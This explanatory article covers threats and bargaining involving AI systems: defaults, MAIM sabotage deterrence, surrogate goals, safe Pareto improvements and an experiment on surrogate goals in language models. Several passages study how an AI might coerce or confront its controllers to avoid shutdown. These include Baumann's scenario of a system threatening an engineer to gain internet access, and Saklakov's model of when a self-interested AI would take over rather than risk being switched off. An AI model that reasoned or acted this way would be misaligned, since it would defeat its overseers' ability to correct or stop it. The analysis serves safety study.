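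AI systems could agree on defaults by writing more detailed contracts than people have the patience for. But custom hasn't settled some of the most important defaults. Suppose an owner tells an AI system to do a task or be switched off. If the default is that the system keeps running, this is a threat, and a system trained not to give in to threats might disobey. If the default is that owners may switch their systems off whenever they like, the owner is only exercising a right. Developers would do well to settle which default applies before they train a system not to give in to threats.

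The table gives a rough judgement of how well each condition would hold in four kinds of situation.

| Condition for restraint | One dominant system facing people | Several systems of similar strength | AI agents bargaining for people | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threatener can predict the target | Likely | Possible with shared code | Likely for widely used models | Doubtful |
| The target can commit to refusing | Hard for most people | Likely | Likely if owners can't interfere | Partly |
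| The target commits first | Only with preparation | Uncertain | Likely | Uncertain |
| Carrying out the threat is costly | Unlikely | Likely for physical harm | Often not | Likely |
| Others can punish the threatener | Unlikely | Likely | Likely, through its owner | Likely, but risky |
| Onlookers discourage threats | Unlikely | Possible | Likely with good records | Possible |
| Values overlap | Depends on training | Uncertain | Limited by owners' interests | Limited |
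| Each side can verify private information | Mostly one-sided | Possible | Possible | Difficult |
| Both sides accept the same default | Unlikely | Uncertain | Likely, through contracts and law | Disputed |

### One dominant system

A system that could easily take Bob's money would not need to threaten him. It would need threats only if he had something it couldn't take by force, such as a password or his willing work, or if force would use more resources than a threat. People facing a dominant system would therefore have more to fear from force than from extortion.

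Threats are more likely earlier, while the system still depends on people. Baumann imagines an AI system that needs internet access to take over the world. It tells Bob, an engineer on the project, that if he doesn't connect it, it will find another way to take over and then kill him. Baumann assumes it would otherwise let him live.

The system would have trouble making this threat credible. Once it was in charge, it would gain nothing by killing Bob, and it can't carry out part of the threat now to show it is serious. Bob may also be able to destroy it first, though it could reply that a later version of itself would carry out the threat. Baumann suspects most people would give in if they hadn't prepared, so he recommends making sure beforehand that someone can deactivate the system.

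Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested system would use force against the people who control it. The system earns one unit of reward in each period that it runs. If it cooperates, there is a probability *h* in each period that people will shut it down for good. If it confronts them, it gives up that period's reward and pays a cost *C*, but nobody can ever shut it down afterwards. With δ as the discount factor, confronting them pays if

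C < δ / (1 − δ) − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − h)).

The first term is the reward the system would receive after taking control, and the second is the reward it would receive by cooperating. If δ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown, *h*, is 1%, these are 99 and 50.25, so the system confronts people unless it would lose more than 48.75 periods' worth of reward by doing so. A less patient system, with a δ of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, would accept a loss of only about 3.7 periods' worth.

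Reducing the chance of shutdown weakens the motive. If *h* falls from 1% to 0.1% in the first case, the most the system would give up falls from 48.75 to about 8. If *h* is zero, it has no reason to confront anyone. But people who promise never to shut a system down also lose their main defence against it, and the system might not believe the promise.

Saklakov then lets people decide whether to shut the system down before it acts. Peace is an equilibrium only if the system would lose by confronting them. If it would gain or break even, people who know this shut it down, and the system fights because it expects to be shut down. A system meets this condition if it strongly dislikes harming people, or if it faces controls strict enough that attempting a takeover would leave it worse off.

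The biggest simplification is that a takeover always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant permanent shutdown, the system in the first case would need about a 51% chance of success to confront people, even if *C* were zero. The equilibrium argument also depends on people knowing the system's incentives and being able to shut it down in time, which is hard to reconcile with a takeover that always succeeds. The two sides can only trust or attack each other, but if they could make binding agreements, the system might accept a promise of continued operation instead of fighting.

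### Several systems of similar strength

Systems of similar strength can retaliate, and those outside a dispute could jointly punish whichever system made the threat. This makes deliberate extortion less attractive than it would be for a dominant system. But the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even very capable AGIs might fail to avoid conflicts that leave them worse off by their own standards, and such systems could still make incompatible commitments.

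Credible threats don't always make the other side more cautious. In Payne's war games, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that were both highly credible used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", because each copy believed the other's threats and escalated instead of backing down. Two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, used nuclear weapons on turn 6 but played for 40 turns. Each pair played only one game, and the rules rewarded escalation, but the games show that two copies of the same model won't necessarily make peace.

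### AI agents bargaining for people

The prospects look best for AI agents that negotiate on behalf of people or companies. Contracts and laws provide a default, and a victim can often sue the agent's owner. The owner can also use the agent as a commitment device. If Bob gives his agent no authority to pay extortionists, Alice gains nothing by threatening the agent. But if Bob can change its instructions within the hour, she will threaten him instead.

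The people who set an agent's policy may not care much about what game theory recommends. A company might forbid profitable threats because they are illegal, and a customer might want to reject an unfair price even at a loss, as people do in the ultimatum game. Governments have to worry about voters. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a deal between the US and China over AI could look like giving in to blackmail, so politics might prevent it even if the deal were good. Anti-war feeling could also push the US into a deal it should reject.

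Such standards can make people safer, as a rule against making threats does, or less safe, as an instruction to avenge every insult does by making threats credible even when carrying them out would harm the threatener. Developers may also neglect the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that AGIs might bargain poorly by default, even if developers could give them the abilities needed for a better strategy.

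### States and the threat of sabotage

States might threaten each other over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state seemed close to building an AI system powerful enough to dominate its rivals, the rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

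*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could use it, instead of retaliating afterwards. This makes the state more like the photographer than like Alice. A state that expects to be destroyed as a result of the project may prefer to sabotage it even without any commitment to do so.

Whether sabotage would work is less clear. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the necessary data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that supplies of the best chips are fragile. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, an earlier response to the original proposal, David Abecassis argued that sabotage would probably only delay a determined rival, since developers can restart training from a saved version. Even Stuxnet,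 the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the US and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but neither stopped the other.

The target could also deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence beforehand.

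In reply to Abecassis and other critics, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. A rival that expects attacks has to spend money on defences, which slows its research. If it keeps going despite repeated warnings, the others learn how determined it is. These are reasonable grounds for using sabotage to slow a race, but a state that expects only a delay has much less reason to give up its project.

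Assurance is a separate problem. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state would lose about as much by halting its AI programme as it would to sabotage. If the programme is worth 100 and either halting or sabotage would reduce this to zero, then by Ellsberg's rule the state should refuse to halt even if sabotage is certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest limiting threats to the most dangerous kinds of development, such as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. If the state can keep ordinary AI work worth 70 by giving up such a recursion, while sabotage would still destroy everything, its threshold falls from 100% to 30% because complying now protects something it values.

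A state's rivals must be able to see that it has complied. Abecassis points out that AI systems take over research gradually, and that a model trained for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so there may be no clear threshold to watch for. MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

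According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires security strong enough to keep AI systems from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make any such arrangement temporary.

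The two sides also disagree about the default. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. This disagreement would make strict refusal policies dangerous, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

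Mazarr fears that constant readiness to attack would lead to a war over ambiguous evidence. He would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and defend their data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient. MAIM's defenders would see heavily protected data centres as a warning sign, because such sites are harder to inspect and sabotage. Mazarr's approach seems safer if progress is gradual and uneven, as he expects. But if one country could suddenly leap ahead, its rivals would still be tempted to attack, and stronger defences might only lead them to attack sooner.

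### Showing restraint

A state that is ahead could also try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse its position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the US might do this if other countries feared that powerful AI would let it threaten their survival. The paper calls such an attack "trampling". The aim is to reassure rivals enough that they don't start a preventive war.

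This is difficult because power could change the US's incentives. A penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country able to dominate the world. The US's intentions could also change, because it will have new leaders and power may change the current ones.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would spend it too if this let it avoid a war until it was strong enough to win. Public promises are a little better, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country could largely ignore what other governments think. Patell and Guest also note that a dominant state could make credible threats while giving up almost nothing, since it would have little to fear from a fight.

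Their more promising idea is a deposit that the US would lose if it attacked. The US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. The US couldn't wait to get its deposit back and then attack, because the chips would stay abroad indefinitely. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, which could be enormous, and a dominant US might be able to seize them in the same attack.

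The US could instead try to make trampling impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also want proof that the US had no secret systems without this restriction, and that the restricted ones wouldn't help build unrestricted successors. Even systems that met these requirements might produce scientific discoveries that the US could turn into weapons.

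The US may not need to reassure a rival completely, though. Suppose the rival would lose 20 by fighting a preventive war that was certain to stop the US, and 100 by being trampled. It attacks only if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled. It thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country such an advantage, a 60% chance that the US would get it first, and an 80% chance that the US would then abuse it. Multiplying these gives 24%, so the rival attacks. If the US could reduce the last figure to 60%, the product would fall to 18% and the rival would hold back, even though it still thought that a dominant US would probably trample it.

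## Redirecting threats to harmless targets

Some threateners will misjudge their targets or ignore their targets' policies, so they will still make and carry out some threats. Surrogate goals have been proposed as a way to make those threats harmless. A surrogate goal is a goal of no real value to its owner, added to draw threats away from what the owner cares about. The threatener still makes the threat and may still carry it out, but against something that doesn't matter to the owner.

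According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann calls the added goal a "honeypot". Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar.

### Burning $100

In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless her competitor Bob leaves the local market. An AI agent makes Bob's decisions. Leaving would cost Bob $500 and gain Alice $300, while the advertisements would cost him $2,000. The agent can't be sure that Alice is serious, and it gives in 80% of the time.

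Bob now gives the agent an extra goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must mind the burning exactly as much as it minds $100 of negative advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (80%) | Alice +$300, Bob −$500 | Alice +$300, Bob −$500 |
| Agent refuses (20%) | Alice −$100, Bob −$2,000 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |
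| Average | Alice +$220, Bob −$800 | Alice +$220, Bob −$400 |

Alice does as well as before, and Bob's average loss halves. The surrogate goal does not reduce his loss when the agent gives in to extortion.

Oesterheld and colleagues see two advantages of surrogate goals over other commitments. First, unlike a policy of refusing every threat, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt Alice. Second, Bob doesn't need to know how strong her position is, whereas he would have to guess what her threat was worth if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

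### What it takes to redirect a threat

Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. Bob has a reason to fake this, because he would do best if she threatened to burn her money and the agent always refused. If she suspects a trick, she will go back to advertisements. For the same reason, Bob must not be able to overrule the agent once the threat arrives.

The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda suggests convincing the threatener with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The agent could use one to show that it has the surrogate goal without showing how it would respond to a particular threat.

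The agent must also give in to the new threat as often as it did to the old one. If it gives in less often, Alice will prefer the old threat. If it gives in more often, Bob loses more money and attracts more threats.

Finally, Alice needs a reason to switch to the new threat, because in the table she is indifferent between the two and might run the advertisements anyway. Bob can make the new threat slightly cheaper for her by having the agent mind $99 of burned money as much as $100 of advertising. This saves her $1 whenever the agent refuses, or 20 cents on average.

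Alternatively, the agent could become a little more resistant to the old threat. If it gave in to threats of advertising only 75% of the time, those threats would be worth $200 to Alice instead of $220. But a threatener who had never heard of the surrogate goal would still threaten to advertise, and Bob's average loss from that threat would rise from $800 to $875.

### The risk of attracting more threats

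A small discount works only if Bob knows what the threatener would lose by carrying out the original threat. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who privately knows what she would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties.

Suppose one competitor owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for $60, while another would lose $140 by running them, because customers would hold them against her. If the surrogate threat is to burn $99, the newspaper owner sticks to advertising. If Bob lowers the amount to $59, both switch, but threatening him is now much cheaper for the second competitor. If she would gain only $20 from his departure, threatening to advertise would lose her $12 on average, so she would have left him alone. Threatening to burn $59 earns her about $4 on average,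 so she now threatens him.

In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) separately considers the case where both sides are unsure about each other but know how unsure they are. There too, it is hard to redirect threats to the surrogate without changing how attractive threats are overall.

The law could make this worse. Threatening to ruin someone's business may be a crime, while threatening to burn your own money may be legal. People who would have been deterred by the law or their conscience from making the first threat might be willing to make the second. Bob would have to make the surrogate threat expensive enough to replace these deterrents, and he can't easily measure how strong they are.

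An agent that really minds burned money might also want to protect this new goal, since it has the same reason to adopt a second surrogate as Bob had to adopt the first. The Effective Altruism Foundation agenda warns that repeating this could lead the threatened agent to give up far more than it would with one surrogate, because each new surrogate has to be more attractive to threaten than the last. If carrying out a threat took 1% fewer resources with each new surrogate, the resources needed would halve after about 69 rounds. An agent that acts as if it had the surrogate goal only when threatened would have no such reason to protect the goal, so this version looks safer.

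### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that makes no player worse off, however the original game would have been played, and makes at least one player better off in some possible outcome.

Suppose you can let two friends play Chicken or give each of them $5. To tell which is better for them, you have to predict how they would play, which is hard because Chicken has several equilibria. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, avoid this difficulty by comparing games with each other. They assume that removing a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, doesn't change how people play. They also assume that people play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming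 the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

If doubling every payoff in Chicken and then adding 4 makes both friends better off in all four outcomes, it is better to let them play that version, even without knowing who would have swerved.

### A safer game of Chicken

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example in which player 2 has a third option, to concede.

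| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The total payoff is highest if player 2 concedes, but player 2 always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. The players can't simply agree on a division either. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5, but they have only 8 to share.

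The players can agree to play a token game instead. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and they reveal the slips together. The slips matter only because the players have bound themselves beforehand to act on the result.

| Slips | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
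| Only player 1's says "dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2's says "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Both say "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to the original without the option to concede. For example, in the equilibrium where both players randomise, each dares one time in six in both games. A player who was confident of winning 5 still expects 5. If both are confident and wrong, each loses 2 instead of 9.

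The crash has to stay fairly bad. If writing "dare" became safe, both players would write it more often, and the new game would no longer reliably improve on the old one.

### Promises that others can check

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) introduced token games in an earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, because they wanted commitments that other people can verify afterwards by watching what the players do. Alice only has to see the slips and what Bob does next to check a token game, whereas she has to understand how Bob's agent makes decisions to trust a surrogate goal. A court or the fear of a bad reputation could therefore enforce a token game. The players can also make their own decisions instead of handing them to an agent.

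The main example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway opened by melting ice. If one sends its navy and the other only announces a claim, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only announce claims, they get 2 each, and if both send navies, they get −10 each. The token game multiplies each payoff by 0.6 and adds 2. This formula gives −4 each for war, although the paper prints −5.5. The countries could get an expected payoff of −4 each by tossing a coin to decide whether to fight or share control.

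If the coin came up "fight", both countries would want to call off the war. If they expected to do so, the slips would no longer carry the same risk, and more countries would write "navy". Token games of this kind therefore need someone to enforce a harm that neither side wants, which is the same credibility problem as before. Being able to detect a broken promise helps only if someone would make the countries keep it.

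The paper also studies two other kinds of promise. In disarmament, players give up certain actions. This can be a safe improvement, but deciding whether a game has a safe improvement of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. In the other kind, players credibly reveal what they would have done by default and agree to do something better instead. If all players can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever the original game could have ended wastefully.

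### When a safe improvement exists

Payments between the players make token games much more useful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper proves exactly when a token game with payments can be a safe improvement. Such an improvement exists if none of the outcomes left after removing dominated actions reaches the highest total payoff in the full game. This is the case in the Chicken example, where the remaining outcomes total at most 6 and conceding brings the total to 8.

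If some remaining outcomes do reach the highest total, an improvement exists only if there is a player for whom all of these are true:

- The player gets the same payoff in every remaining outcome with the highest total.
- That payoff is the best or worst the player can get in the remaining outcomes.
- The player has at least one other possible payoff.

When an outcome has the highest total payoff, no player can get more unless another gets less, so its payoffs must stay the same. If two different payoffs for the same player must stay the same, the formula that converts old payoffs into new ones can't change any of that player's payoffs.

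The paper also lets players destroy some of their own payoff, which can, surprisingly, help. With two players, this works if none of the remaining outcomes is efficient in the full game. It also works if exactly one remaining pair of payoffs is efficient, provided that this pair gives some player their best remaining payoff and that player also has a lower one.

Alice's threat to press her button fails all these tests. Suppose she either makes a binding threat or stays silent, and Bob's policy is either to pay or to refuse. Peace and successful extortion both have the highest total payoff, but each player's payoff differs between the two outcomes, so no token game between them can make a refused threat less harmful.

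A surrogate goal gets around this because Bob's agent doesn't share his preferences. The agent sees a burned $100 as a disaster, so it behaves as it would have in the original game, while Bob loses nothing. If Bob were playing for himself, he would refuse.

Another way around it is to bring in an outsider. Before playing a token version of their game, Alice and Bob could sell someone a contract that pays out if the game ends in a refused threat. Alice would then pay the contract's owner $500 instead of pressing the button, and Bob would pay the owner $10,000. Both would lose as much as if she had pressed it, so their incentives would be the same. If the buyer saw a 5% chance of this outcome, the contract would be worth $525, which Alice and Bob could share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such contracts can improve almost any game in which the players' total payoff varies.

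However, the contract gives its owner an interest in conflict. The proof assumes that the owner can't influence the players and that the players don't learn the price before they play. Those assumptions would be risky if the contract were worth billions.

### How often it works in random games

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine actions for each player.

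| Method | Share of games with a safe improvement |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game in which players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in 33% of all the games a token game with payments could help only one player. Both could gain in about 13%, and in most of those they preferred different improvements, so they would have had to bargain over which to use. Payments made this bargaining harder because they let one player gain at the other's expense.

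These percentages come from random tables of numbers, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often one would help in a real conflict. In particular, the 6.4% for changed goals is weak evidence about surrogate goals, which are meant for threats.

### Would players agree to it?

A player might distrust even a safe improvement, worrying that accepting it would weaken their bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this problem using programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default way to play. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs specify the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they stick to their defaults.

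They prove that adding this step never lowers a player's expected payoff if the player is certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The result holds for almost any other beliefs the player has about what programs the others will submit.

The programs must still specify the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program. Under similar assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome.

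In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get 0. With renegotiation, both get at least 1. In the button game, the same guarantee would mean that Alice never loses money and Bob never loses more than $1,000. Players can't always count on doing better than this minimum.

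The argument depends heavily on the assumption about punishment. DiGiovanni had earlier objected that a rival might demand more from someone willing to use such procedures. Renegotiation could also make players bolder. In Chicken without the option to concede, the guarantee is worth 1 to each player. If both know that a clash will end in this minimum, daring is never worse than swerving, because it brings 5 rather than 3 if the other swerves and 1 if the other dares. Both may then dare and get 1, when they might otherwise have swerved and got 3. The token game avoids this by keeping a clash just as bad relative to the other outcomes.

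### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported what they believed was the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

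The models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer models may behave differently.

Before testing surrogate goals, the researchers had to deal with how the models responded to threats by default. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others gave in even to pointless threats, and strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspected that pointless threats are rare in the models' training text. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves unless paid $100, the target probably has some reason to mind.

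A model that refuses every threat already treats both threats alike, and one that gives in to every threat isn't responding to the harm. Neither was suitable for the test, so the researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats and give in to highly effective ones. The experiment shows whether a surrogate goal can preserve this pattern of responses, not whether the pattern is sensible or what models would do without the instructions.

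They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the ordinary ones.
- **Three steps.** One prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat. If so, a second prompt asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
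- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same, except that fine-tuning has taught the model to do the rewriting.

The three-step method keeps each prompt separate, so the model that gives the final answer isn't told that the threat was harmless. That information might make it less likely to give in.

For each scenario, the researchers estimated how often the original model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat, usually from 20 answers each. They then averaged the squared difference between these two probabilities across scenarios. A perfect score is zero, and a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about three percentage points.

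Fine-tuning did best, the three-step methods did almost as well, and simple prompting did much worse. But the researchers could fine-tune only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal should change only how the model responds to threats. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. To test this, the researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the model could reason in writing first and by more than 10% when it could not.

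Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. Prompting did not have this effect on GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers preferred the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

These results show that a model can give in to harmless threats about as often as to harmful ones. The experiment had no threatener, so it did not test whether a threatener would believe that the model has the surrogate goal or choose to threaten that goal. The three-step method may have an advantage here too, since Alice could probably check a short program that rewrites threats more easily than she could check a model's values.

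The models also had only two choices, to give in or not. A real business could answer negative advertising with advertising of its own, but there is no obvious equivalent response to someone burning money. Threats that involve a third party raise a similar problem, because burning money may not affect that party. In such cases, the designer would first have to decide what it means to respond to both threats in the same way.
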